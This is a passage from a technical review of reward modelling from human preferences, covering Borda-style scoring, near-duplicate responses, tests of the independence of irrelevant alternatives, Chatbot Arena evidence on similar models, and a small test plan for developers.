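There is also a case for using the Borda count to settle disagreements. Halpern and colleagues note that it favours broadly acceptable options over ones that some people love and others reject. Red is nobody's last choice, while 40% of the population puts blue last, so someone seeking a compromise might reasonably choose red. Critics reply that such a rule rewards blandness. A language model tuned on these scores might avoid any answer with a distinctive style, even one that most raters would choose over each alternative.

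### How much can be lost

A developer may care about how much raters benefit from a response as well as how many prefer it, but pairwise choices only partly reveal the size of the benefit. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer A to B by 1.8 points of utility, that 30% prefer B to A by 6 points, and that each rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Raters would choose A about 60% of the time, much as they would if everyone preferred A by 0.4 points. But in the divided group, B's average utility is about half a point higher than A's. No method can distinguish the two groups from the pairwise percentages alone.

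Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how bad the result can be. They give each rater utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that the rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with score gaps equal to η times the utility gaps. A larger η means more consistent choices. They then compare the highest average utility that any response achieves with the average utility of the Borda winner, which is the response that tuning would always select without a drift penalty. The ratio is at most

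[(η/2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))]².

| η | Chance that a rater picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 6.4 |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 25 |

The guarantee holds for any number of responses and any sampling policy, so the policy can change which response wins, but the loss stays bounded. The guarantee weakens as raters become more consistent, because their choices then reveal less about how strongly they prefer one response to another. A rater with η = 10 picks a response worth 0.5 more than its rival 99.3% of the time, almost as often as when the gap is 1. When choices are noisier, win rates follow the size of the utility gap more closely, and the Borda winner is nearly as good as the best response.

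These are limits on the worst case, and typical losses could be far smaller. Halpern and colleagues' 2026 survey compares them with what other methods could achieve. For large η, the worst ratio for scores fitted to pairs is at least about η, and the upper limit grows with η². If each rater contributes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below about η/2, and the maximal lottery achieves that ratio. So some of the possible loss comes from using one score per response, but a large part comes from the data.

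Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, measure a different loss, which is how much worse the scores predict raters' choices than a model that knew every pairwise percentage. Their measure of conflict is the sum of the log odds around a loop of three responses, which was 0.81 for A, B and C. They prove that the extra loss is at least

(1/18) × average of [m × (loop sum)²],

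where the average is over random sets of three responses and m is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the three pairs. In the cycle of two-thirds majorities, with the responses equally common, this comes to 0.012, and the actual extra loss is 0.038. The proof assumes that the model's predictions are never more lopsided than the true percentages. Dong and colleagues call this a mild condition, but it excludes the best fit for A, B and C, which predicts 57% for a pair that ties.

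They also argue that a richer embedding can make matters worse. If the embedding represents two responses identically, the network must give them the same score, which loses information but may also hide a cycle. A more detailed embedding separates the responses and exposes the cycle. In their experiments, which included public datasets of preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total extra loss was often lowest for embeddings of intermediate size.

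A network with a richer embedding could ignore the added detail and give the same scores as it would with a cruder one. So with unlimited data, perfect training and no restriction on the scores, a richer embedding can't raise the lowest achievable loss. If a developer sees the loss rise, the more likely causes are too few comparisons or imperfect training, and switching to a cruder embedding would not make the raters' preferences any easier to reconcile.

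## Near-duplicate responses

Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's probability concentrates around a small number of meanings and styles, so when it answers the same question many times, its responses often differ only in phrasing, order or length. How many versions of an answer raters see depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the responses, and may have little to do with what people prefer.

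Some near-duplicates only waste raters' effort. If a model writes detailed answers 80% of the time and brief ones otherwise, 68% of random pairs contain two answers of the same kind, and comparing them doesn't show which kind raters prefer. Near-duplicates can also change the scores of other responses, and with some training methods they can make a language model write the less popular answer most of the time.

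### How a copy changes other scores

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) simulate raters who compare descriptions of Paris that focus on romance, art or food. 40% of the raters rank the topics romance, art, food; 30% rank them food, romance, art; and 30% rank them art, food, romance. So 70% prefer romance to art, 70% prefer art to food, and 60% prefer food to romance.

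Now suppose the developer adds descriptions of restaurants, which raters value exactly as much as descriptions of food. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rates, as the Borda count does. The table shows those rates, assuming that every pairing of topics is equally common, raters always follow their rankings, and two descriptions of the same topic tie.

| Topic | Average win rate with three topics | With restaurants added |
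|---|---|---|
| Romance | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Art | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Food | 46.7% | 47.5% |
| Restaurants | | 47.5% |

Art overtakes romance, although no rater has changed their mind, because art beats food more often than romance does. With more copies of food, art's average win rate would rise towards 70% and romance's would fall towards 40%. Someone who wanted art to win could therefore add many descriptions of food to the data without falsifying any preferences.

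Votes can't split between two descriptions, but the copies change the distribution of comparisons. This matters here because the raters' preferences form a cycle, which giving each response a single score can't fit.

### A definition of robustness

The economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987 that adding a duplicate candidate to an election should not change the result. Procaccia and colleagues require more of a reward model, because developers use all the scores and copies of a text are rarely exact. They represent each response as a point in space, such as its embedding, and assume that every rater gives nearby responses similar values.

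A method is then robust to near-copies if, for every set of responses and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 with the following property. Whenever the developer adds a response x′ within ε of an existing response x,

|new score of x − new score of x′| ≤ δ, and

|new score of z − old score of z| ≤ δ for every existing response z.

The requirement applies only when the data match the population's true preferences for every pair. With less data, the developer may learn something new from comparisons of a copy.

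The standard method fails this test. It minimises the Bradley–Terry loss plus a regularisation penalty, λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores, which keeps the scores finite. At the minimum,

actual average win rate of x = predicted average win rate of x + λ s(x).

The right-hand side rises with s(x), so the method still ranks responses by their actual average win rates. Procaccia and colleagues prove the failure with three types of rater, who rank the responses as in the Paris example but choose less consistently. Adding an exact copy of the third-placed response lowers the leader's average win rate from 53% to 51% and raises the runner-up's from 50% to 53%. The copy is at distance zero, so changing ε can't prevent the failure, and neither can collecting more comparisons.

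### Weighting responses by the space around them

Their remedy weights each response by the share of the response space that lies nearest to it. They multiply the loss for each pair by the weights of both responses, and each response's penalty by its own weight.

In one illustration, the response space is a unit square with responses at three of its corners. A near-copy of one of those responses is then added.

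| Position of response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | | 0.395 |

The corner and its near-copy have a combined weight of 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 that the corner had alone. The weighted fit ranks responses by their average win rate, counting each opponent in proportion to its weight, so a tight cluster counts about the same however many members it has. If food and restaurants shared a weight of one-third in the Paris example, romance would return to 53.3% and art to 50%. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit meets their definition.

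Within the pair, though, the near-copy gets sixteen times the corner's weight. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object that very similar items can get very different weights, and that the weights jump when a near-copy becomes exact. As the near-copy slides along the edge of the square towards the corner, the corner's weight shrinks towards zero, but when the two coincide, each gets about 0.19. The uneven split hardly matters with unlimited comparisons, because the two responses have nearly the same score and only their combined weight affects the others. With few comparisons, raters' judgements of the corner response barely affect the fit.

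Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, construct weights that avoid the problem and work with any measure of distance. They link all items closer than a cut-off distance and group linked items that have exactly the same neighbours. In the simplest version, each group gets an equal share of the weight, split equally among its members. They then average the weights over every cut-off up to a maximum. With a maximum of 0.5, the two near-copies in the square would get 0.183 each and the other corners 0.317 each. Their main application is coordinated posting on social media, so how well these weights work for reward models is a separate question.

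### The Paris experiment

Procaccia and colleagues also tested their method on text. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the descriptions of Paris and simulated all three types of rater. For each of 1,000 comparisons, the researchers drew two topics and a type of rater at random. They then made a second dataset the same way, adding restaurants as a fourth topic, and trained small neural networks on embeddings of the descriptions.

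On average over 20 training runs, the standard fit scored romance highest on the first dataset and art highest on the second, as expected from the win rates. The weighted fit gave each topic roughly the same average score on both datasets.

To calculate the weights, the researchers had to set the boundaries of the response space. They used a 1,500-dimensional cube and estimated each response's share from 100,000 random points, or about 50 per response. They acknowledge that much of the cube may correspond to no reasonable answer. When they used a second space, closer to the observed responses, romance again came first on both datasets.

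The experiment shows that copies can reverse a ranking and that weighting can prevent the reversal, but it doesn't measure how often either happens. The researchers chose a population whose preferences form a cycle and asked for each topic explicitly, whereas ordinary descriptions of Paris might mix all three topics. They call for work on how common near-copies are in practice and which populations make them harmful.

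Their theory also assumes that the developer knows the win rate for every pair, which would take many comparisons of each. In the experiment, as in most reward modelling, each response appeared in only one comparison. The weighting worked anyway, which is encouraging, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

The guarantee also depends on the choice of distance. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers no longer have to detect duplicates but must still specify which responses count as close. An embedding might put "take this medicine with food" very near "do not take this medicine with food". The weighted fit would then treat the two as copies, but raters who know the medicine would value them very differently.

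Giving equal weight to equal areas of space is also a questionable goal. A garbled response far from all the others could get a large weight, so beating it would count heavily even though the language model almost never writes anything like it. The ordinary fit weights responses by how often they appear, which avoids this problem when the comparisons come from the current model.

### When probability is the score

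Xu and colleagues found a different problem with copies, which arises even when one score per response fits every pair. It affects inclusive learning, a method intended to make a language model reflect the range of people's preferences. If 60% of people prefer one kind of answer, the model should write that kind about 60% of the time. The method uses the log of a response's probability as its score, so the predicted chance that A beats B is

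π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)),

where π is the probability that the language model writes each response.

Take the earlier population, in which 60% of raters prefer one kind of answer and 40% the other, and suppose there are ten possible answers of the majority's kind and m of the minority's. To match the raters' choices, the model must make each majority answer 1.5 times as likely as each minority answer. Adding up the answers of each kind gives

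P(majority's kind) = (10 × 1.5) / (10 × 1.5 + m) = 15 / (15 + m).

With m = 10, the model writes the kind of response the majority prefers 60% of the time, as intended. With m = 100, it does so only 13% of the time, although the raters' preferences are the same and the model still predicts every pair correctly.

The red-bus problem arises here even when raters see only two responses at a time. Inclusive learning gives each response the share that a logit model would predict if people chose from all possible responses at once. A hundred wordings of the minority's answer therefore count as a hundred separate options, as buses in a hundred colours would.

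Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) has the same weakness. It trains the model to make the chosen response more likely than the rejected one by a fixed margin in log-probability. With these raters, plenty of data and a margin of 1, each majority answer would be about 2.7 times as likely as each minority answer. The model would write the majority's kind of answer 73% of the time at m = 10 but 21% at m = 100. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the majority's share falls towards zero under both methods as m grows.

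Tuning against a reward model avoids this problem because it adjusts the original model's probabilities instead of replacing them. Suppose the original model writes the kind of response the majority prefers 80% of the time. With scores that match the raters' choices and a penalty coefficient of 1, tuning raises that to 86%, whether the other 20% was spread over ten wordings or a hundred. DPO also avoids the problem, because it scores a response by its new probability relative to its original one.

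Xu and colleagues argue that inclusive learning and SLiC would favour long answers, because a longer text can usually be reworded in more ways. They imagine one idea that takes about ten words to express and another that takes about a thousand, with 60% of people preferring the first. If one word in ten had a single interchangeable synonym, the short answer would have two versions and the long one 2^100, or about 10^30. Both methods would push the model strongly towards the long answer.

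This prediction comes from a simplified model, not from measurements of trained language models. Inclusive learning would fully match the raters' choices only if it made each of those 10^30 texts two-thirds as likely as each version of the short answer. Real training would probably stop well short of that, because data is limited and the model is penalized for drifting from the original.

### Removing, grouping or reweighting copies

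The developer can easily handle exact copies by pooling all their comparisons under one response. Procaccia and colleagues note that this is enough to make the standard fit robust to exact copies. However, a language model rarely writes the same long answer twice.

To remove near-copies, the developer needs a similarity cut-off, and Berriaud and colleagues argue that no cut-off can reliably separate duplicates from independent texts. Response A may be close enough to B to count as a copy, and B close enough to C, while A and C are too far apart. Deleting responses also discards comparisons that someone has paid for.

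Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as one response. This keeps the comparisons and gives each group many of them, which is closer to what their theory assumes. However, it hides differences within a group. If one version of an answer contains a factual error, its losses will lower the score of every other version in the group. Some groups may still be near-copies of each other.

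Reweighting keeps the responses separate and needs no single cut-off, but uneven weights make the estimates less precise. Suppose 900 of 1,000 comparisons involve one cluster, and the developer reweights them so that together they count as much as the other 100. The estimates would then be about as precise as with 360 equally weighted comparisons. Calculating the weights also takes time. The method of Berriaud and colleagues needs the distance between every two items, which means 28 distances for eight responses to one prompt but about 125 billion for a dataset of 500,000 responses.

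Many datasets have only one pair of responses per prompt, so there are no copies within a prompt to reweight. The network may still learn from a style of answer that recurs across thousands of prompts. Procaccia and colleagues suggest treating each prompt and response together as one item, and expect similar theoretical results to hold.

Replacing scores with a maximal lottery solves only part of the problem. Halpern and colleagues report that exact copies of a response don't affect the lottery, but near-copies can, however close they are. If the only two options are a response and its near-copy, and 50.1% of raters prefer the near-copy, the lottery will always pick the near-copy. That switch is harmless because the two are almost the same, but it shows how sensitive the method is to tiny majorities.

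Before choosing a remedy, a developer can check whether near-duplicates affect the other responses' scores by doubling the weight of every comparison between one cluster and the other responses, then refitting the reward model. This has nearly the same effect as adding a copy of each member of the cluster, and it requires no new ratings. If the other responses' scores are almost unchanged, copies of that cluster are probably doing little harm.

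## Testing the assumption on one's own data

Refitting a reward model with one cluster weighted more heavily shows how much copies affect the scores, but it reuses the old ratings, so it can't show whether raters obey IIA. Testing that requires choice sets that show the same two responses beside different alternatives, and testing the product rule requires pairs that form a loop. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, point out that when the choice sets form no loops, any results are consistent with IIA. Most preference datasets contain neither kind of comparison, so a developer who wants to run either test usually has to collect some ratings for it.

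### Changing the third response

Suppose 300 raters choose among A, B and C, where C is a near-copy of A. Another 300, assigned at random, choose among A, B and D, where D resembles neither A nor B.

| List | Choose A | Choose B | Choose the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 80 | 150 | 70 |
| A, B, D | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The log odds of B over A are ln(150/80) = 0.63 on the first list and zero on the second. IIA predicts that they are the same on both lists. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts for A and B. Here it is 0.20, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

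Detecting smaller shifts takes far more data. An equally good copy can cause a shift of at most 0.69 by splitting votes. If the three responses are about equally popular, a developer needs about 200 ratings of each list for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size, and about 9,400 of each for a shift of 0.1. Luce made a similar rough calculation in the book that introduced his model and, as Seshadri and Ugander recount, concluded that a convincing test seemed to need thousands of choices.

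They also prove that a test sensitive to every possible violation is hopeless for more than a few options. Let δ be the smallest violation worth detecting, measured as the distance between the true choice probabilities and the nearest ones that satisfy IIA. With n responses and every possible choice set in play, the number of ratings must grow at least as fast as

√n × 2^(n/2) / [(log n)^(5/2) × δ²].

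Every two extra responses roughly double the number of choices a test needs, because raters could obey IIA in every set but one, and the test has to find that one. If raters compare only pairs, the bound falls to order n/δ². Seshadri and Ugander also call the pairs-only test a test of IIA, but it tests the product rule. Both results are lower bounds, and neither comes with a test that achieves it. In practice, they are a reason to pick one suspected violation, such as vote-splitting between near-copies, and design the choice sets around it.

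### The Hausman–McFadden test

Economists usually have data in which everyone chose from the same list, so they can't compare choices across different lists. *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model* (Hausman and McFadden, 1984) gives a test that needs only one list. If IIA holds, an analyst can delete one option, along with everyone who chose it, and the estimated weights on attributes should stay the same apart from noise.

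The bus example shows how a violation would appear. Suppose fares vary from day to day. When the red bus costs slightly more than the blue one, nearly all riders take the blue one, but when both fares rise, few riders start driving. A logit fitted to bus riders alone therefore gives price a much larger weight than a logit fitted to all three options, whose price weight is a compromise between these two responses.

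With a single weight b, the test statistic is

H = (b from the subset − b from the full set)² / (variance from the subset − variance from the full set).

The test subtracts the variances because the full set gives the more precise estimate when IIA holds, as Croissant explains in the help page for a statistical package. If the weight is 2.0 with variance 0.09 on the subset, and 1.2 with variance 0.04 on the full set, H is 12.8. That is well above 3.84, the value H would exceed only 5% of the time if IIA held.

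The Hausman-McFadden test has a poor record. In a finite sample, the two estimated variances can come out in the wrong order, which makes H negative even though in theory it cannot be. Vijverberg (2011), in *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test*, traces this to an improper variance matrix and warns that positive values can also mislead. Seshadri and Ugander report that simulations by Fry and Harris, and later by Cheng and Long, found similar problems with all tests that work by deleting an option. These tests often rejected IIA when it held, even in very large samples, and often failed to detect violations.

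The test has two further limits in reward modelling. It needs at least three options because, as *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (2024) notes, the statistic is always zero with two. It also needs attributes that several options share. If everyone sees the same list and each response has its own separately estimated score, deleting response C doesn't change the counts for A and B, so the test compares two identical numbers. A developer with best-of-four data could delete one language model's responses and check whether the weight on length changes, but would learn more from a few hundred new ratings on lists that differ.

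*Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model* also proposes fitting a more general model that contains the logit as a special case and checking whether the extra parameters matter. This test has power only against violations that the general model describes.

### Decoys

A third option can also affect a choice without splitting the vote. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported experiments in which the third option, a decoy, was worse in every respect than one of the other two options, but not worse in every respect than the other. If the choice is between an accurate, curt answer and a friendly, vague one, the decoy could be a vaguer and somewhat less friendly version of the second. Almost nobody picks the decoy, but adding it raises the share of people who pick the friendly answer it resembles.

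This is a stronger violation than the red bus example. In any random utility model, including those that let similar options share random terms, adding an option can reduce the votes for the others but not increase them.

In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that the decoy effect appeared when numbers described the options but mostly vanished when people saw pictures or tried the product. Raters judge responses by reading them, so decoys may matter less for text than for lists of prices and scores.

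Decoys complicate the test with a near-copy. A copy as good as the original takes votes from it, but a slightly but visibly worse copy might increase the original's votes. The two effects could cancel and leave the odds unchanged.

### Loops of pairs in Chatbot Arena

If language model A beats model C 70% of the time and model B beats C 60% of the time, then under the product rule A should beat B about 61% of the time. A tester can compute this figure from each opponent that A and B share and compare it with how often A actually beats B.

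In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 direct contests that didn't end in a tie. Under the assumption, their results against other models implied 60.3%. The sampling error on the direct figure is only about half a percentage point.

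To see whether this was typical, they fitted the model

log odds of i over j = k × (s(i) − s(j)),

where k is 1 for unrelated models and takes a separate value for each kind of relative. They call k the decisiveness of the votes. With k above 1, the better model wins more often than the scores imply.

| Treatment of the data | Versions of one model | Sizes of one generation | Other models from one lab |
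|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, ties dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties kept as a separate outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties counted as half a win each | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Separate scores for every week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Each model's first four weeks dropped | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Newer models, 2025 votes | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

The 95% intervals in the main analysis are 1.20 to 1.76, 1.14 to 1.34 and 1.01 to 1.19. A multiplier of 1.37 changes a predicted 55% to 57% and a predicted 70% to 76%. The direct check through shared opponents gives similar results. In that check, a slope of 1 means that the direct log odds match the implied ones. The slopes are 0.99 for unrelated pairs and 1.28, 1.23 and 1.10 for the three kinds of relative.

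Using weekly scores addresses the concern that siblings met their opponents at different times, when the voters or the models had changed. As a placebo, Bakshi and colleagues estimated a multiplier for unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other, and it was 0.99. The main weakness of the evidence is the small number of models. The main result rests on 17 pairs of versions and 49 pairs of sizes, and in the 2025 data the three multipliers together differ clearly from 1, although each alone is uncertain.

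A random utility model can explain this if the random parts of two models' utilities are correlated. Bakshi and colleagues assume that these parts are normally distributed, as the psychologist Louis Thurstone did, with correlation ρ. The standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities is then proportional to √(1 − ρ). For example, a voter who dislikes the style of one Llama model dislikes the other's too, so the dislike cancels and the vote depends more on the real difference between them. If unrelated models have uncorrelated random parts, a multiplier of 1.37 implies a correlation of 0.47 between versions.

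This is the red-bus problem as it appears in pairwise comparisons. The usual example doesn't reveal it, because the two buses are exactly equal and a gap of zero stays zero however it is scaled. If the red bus were a penny cheaper, almost every rider would choose it over the blue one, while the split between car and bus would hardly change.

Similarity in the answers' wording predicted decisiveness better than similarity in their meaning. In the 2025 votes, k was 12% higher for each standard deviation of extra similarity in wording, and family membership added almost nothing after accounting for wording. In the 2024 votes, formatting was the best single predictor, and family membership still mattered. Both findings are associations and don't establish causes, since models from one family write alike for many reasons.

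About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, and a correction based on the nested logit leaves the leaderboard's ranking almost the same. The errors are in the odds between related models, where the log-odds are about 9% too close to zero. A developer deciding whether a new version beats the old one needs those odds and should compare the two directly. In simulations from the fitted model, about 260 direct votes gave the win rate to within three points, but votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 points however many the developer collected.

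### Hard to tell apart

An account based on attention predicts the opposite for similar pairs. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, supposes that raters have limited time and notice some differences more easily than others. The log odds are then

default + β × (true score gap),

where the default covers habits such as picking the first response, and β is small when the difference is hard to see. Two long answers might be identical except that one gives the wrong dose of a drug. The gap is large, but a rater who skims will choose almost at random, and a Bradley–Terry model will conclude that the answers are about equally good.

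Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most raters prefer the better response in every pair. In an example from Xing, A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters prefer A to each of the others 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because the flaw that separates those two is obvious. If all three pairs are equally common, B has the highest average win rate and gets the highest score.

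Xing also tested the product rule on an earlier, smaller set of Arena votes, with 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models. The test measures the share of the variation in log odds that runs around loops of models, which no set of scores can reproduce. That share was 4.2%, against an average of 2.5% in simulated votes that followed the Bradley–Terry model, and only 0.8% of the simulations had a share that high. One score per model therefore doesn't fit the votes, though the misfit is small. Counting ties as half wins made the result only borderline significant. Xing acknowledges that pooling different voters and prompts could produce the same pattern.

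The Arena results support Bakshi and colleagues on the direction of the effect. Bakshi and colleagues point out that near-copies should look less decisive if attention is the main influence, but in fact look more decisive. However, 44% of votes between versions of one model are ties, compared with 35% between unrelated models, and some of the voters who chose a tie may have missed a real difference. The multipliers in the main analysis describe only the voters who saw enough of a difference to choose, and counting ties as half wins brings all three multipliers closer to 1. Many preference datasets force a choice, so a rater who would have called a tie has to guess. In such data, near-copies could look less decisive than they do in Arena.

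Pairwise choices alone can't distinguish a change in β from a change in the gap, because doubling β and halving the gap gives the same odds. Xing suggests also recording how long raters take to choose. In a laboratory task where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, a single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but response times carried some. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

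### From models to responses

An Arena score describes a model across all prompts, while a reward model scores a response to one prompt. IIA can hold for every prompt and still fail when comparisons from different prompts are pooled. Suppose two sibling models, S1 and S2, are strong at coding and weak at writing, an outsider T has the opposite strengths, and an unrelated model U is equally good at both. The exponentials of their scores are as follows.

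| Prompt | S1 | S2 | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Writing | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

On each prompt, choices follow the logit exactly. When raters choose among S1, U and T, each model wins a third of the time overall. When S2 replaces U, T wins 37% of the time and S1 wins 31%. The log odds of T over S1 rise by 0.17, even though choices on every prompt satisfy IIA. Anyone building a leaderboard has to account for this shift, but a reward model that scores each prompt separately would predict it correctly.

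Bakshi and colleagues tested for both kinds of shift with language models as judges, because Arena never shows three answers. Eight models answered 200 Arena prompts. Four other models each picked the best answer from pairs and from lists of three, making 138,400 judgments in all. The lists held answers from either two siblings and an outsider, or one of those siblings, the same outsider and an unrelated model about as strong as the sibling it replaced. The shift in the table is the rise in the log odds of the outsider over the sibling that appears in both lists when the other sibling is also on the list.

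| Judge | Pooled over prompts | Within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | +0.14 | +0.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.13 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.07 | −0.10 |
| Average (95% interval) | +0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) | +0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) |

Pooled over prompts, a sibling takes votes mostly from its twin, but the effect is about a seventh of the 0.69 that two interchangeable and equally good answers would produce. The average effect within prompts could be zero. The two positive within-prompt results are clearly different from zero, unlike the two negative ones, so some judges may split their votes between similar answers to the same prompt while others don't. The siblings also tended to do well on the same prompts, as in the example, which would explain part of the pooled effect.

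Human ratings gave a similarly mixed result. In PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated up to four answers on one screen, ratings were more strongly correlated between versions of the same model (0.50) than between unrelated models (0.14). But only Claude 2.0 and 2.1 clearly split votes, with a shift of 0.40. The average shift was close to zero for pairs that differed only in size and for other pairs from the same lab.

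The pairs that matter most for reward models are two samples from one language model, which are often near-copies. Bakshi and colleagues looked for extra decisiveness in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries, collected by OpenAI researchers and released in 2020. They modelled the quality of each summary separately, so that variation in a language model's output wouldn't be mistaken for extra decisiveness. Pairs from the same model had a decisiveness multiplier of 1.17 (interval 1.08 to 1.24).

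Several checks cast doubt on that figure. Fitting the training and validation data separately gave multipliers of 1.02 and 1.08, both lower than the combined estimate and neither clearly above 1. Comparisons between summaries with more similar meanings were less decisive, the reverse of the Arena pattern. When the researchers simulated data with known multipliers, the method's estimates were off by up to about half the size of the effect. They call the result inconclusive. If the multiplier were real, DPO's single constant β would misstate the score gaps between samples from one model.

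### When language models do the rating

Many developers now use language models as judges. Two further studies from 2026 tested IIA in language models that choose from a list, but neither involved judging responses. They show how the other options on a list can affect a model's odds of choosing one option over another, not how often this happens when a model judges responses.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a commercial service that reads a text and assigns a probability to each option on a list. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls. They started with two labels, the correct one for the text and its strongest rival, then added a third. Even an absurd third label, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically moved the log odds between the first two by 0.20 to 0.23 in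 the two main datasets, more than repeated calls would produce by chance.

They also ran the red-bus experiment directly by adding a paraphrase of the wrong label. The correct label's average probability fell from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas the logit model predicts a fall to about 49%. The paraphrase therefore took its share almost entirely from the original wrong label, though it got only about a third of their combined probability rather than half.

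For comparison, Rajput and colleagues tested a small model that scores each option separately and then normalises. Its odds barely changed, as expected, although a paraphrase did lower the probability of the correct label. A reward model works the same way, so if a judge reads all the responses together and its odds depend on the list, the reward model cannot reproduce that dependence. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option also removed the dependence, but the top-scoring option was then correct 8.7 percentage points less often.

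In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between two investment portfolios, then added a third with a lower return and a higher risk than either. Their index is 1 when the odds between the first two stay the same. Average scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. For a single comparison, those values would mean that the odds changed by factors of about 1.2 and 15. The models nearly always preferred an outright improvement and seldom ranked portfolios in a cycle. The change was mainly in the strength of their preferences. This experiment differs from the classic decoy experiment because the third portfolio was worse than both of the others.

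The least stable models in that study also tended to favour a particular position on the list most strongly. This position bias also affects judges of text. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that 55.4% of verdicts from a panel of open-weight judges reversed when the two responses swapped places. Random guessing would give at most 50%, so the judges must often have been following position. They also favoured answers from their own model family by 3 to 8 percentage points. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that weaker judges produce more cycles. According to research reviewed in *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), position bias and cycles are both concentrated in pairs of similar quality, so a test with near-copies uses the pairs on which judges are least reliable.

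Showing every order equally often reduces the effect of position, but doesn't remove it entirely in lists of three. Suppose that a judge picks a position at random 30% of the time and otherwise chooses attentively, preferring B to A by two to one. If the third response is so weak that it wins none of the attentive choices, B beats A by 1.7 to one overall. If it is so strong that it wins 80% of them, random picks make up most of the votes for A and B, and the odds fall to 1.3 to one. The odds change even though the judge's real preferences obey IIA, so the responses swapped in as the third option should be about equally strong.

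### A small test plan

A developer can test for vote-splitting with 200 prompts of the kind the reward model will face. Each prompt needs five responses:

- A and B, which differ in style and each appeal to some raters
- a paraphrase of A that is as good as A
- U and V, which resemble neither A nor B and are about as popular as the paraphrase in a pilot

Raters see a list of three responses and pick the best one. Every list contains A and B, and the third response is the paraphrase, U or V. Each of the three lists appears once in each of its six possible orders, for 3,600 ratings in total. The developer should assign lists to raters at random, so that the same mix of people sees each list, and should write down the planned analysis before collecting any data.

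The main result is the change in the log odds of B over A when the paraphrase replaces U. With 1,200 ratings per list, its standard error is about 0.1, so the test will usually detect a shift of 0.3. The developer should calculate the change twice, once from the pooled counts and once by comparing the odds within each prompt and averaging the results. The developer should estimate its uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, because ratings of the same responses are not independent. Swapping U for V is the control and should not change the log odds.

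Some raters have no stable preference. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to justify their choices between two responses, but sometimes showed them the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating items in later sessions to find such raters. Repeating a tenth of the lists would show how much choices vary when nothing has changed. With a model as judge, it is practical to run every list twice. Rajput and colleagues square each shift and subtract the part that the differences between repeats would explain, which avoids mistaking noise for a violation.

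The product rule needs more ratings per prompt and fewer prompts. For 20 prompts, the developer plants one small error in a copy of A and has 60 raters compare each pair among A, the flawed copy and B, half in each order. The quantity to average over prompts is

log odds(A over copy) − [log odds(A over B) − log odds(copy over B)].

Adding half a vote to every count avoids infinite values when raters are unanimous about a pair. The plan requires another 3,600 ratings and gives a standard error of about 0.1. If the implied gap were 0.6, the Arena multiplier of 1.37 would produce an average of 0.22, which would be only just detectable. Raters should be able to call a tie, and the developer should record how long they take and analyse ties both as half wins and as missing data.

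| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The paraphrase helps B, pooled and within prompts | Near-copies split votes, so favourites from longer lists will mislead the reward model |
| The paraphrase helps B only when pooled | A and its paraphrase are strong on the same prompts, which matters for leaderboards more than for reward models |
| The paraphrase helps A | Raters treat it as a decoy, or it is worse than intended |
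| Swapping U for V also moves the odds | Position habits, unequal strength or something else in the third response is at work |
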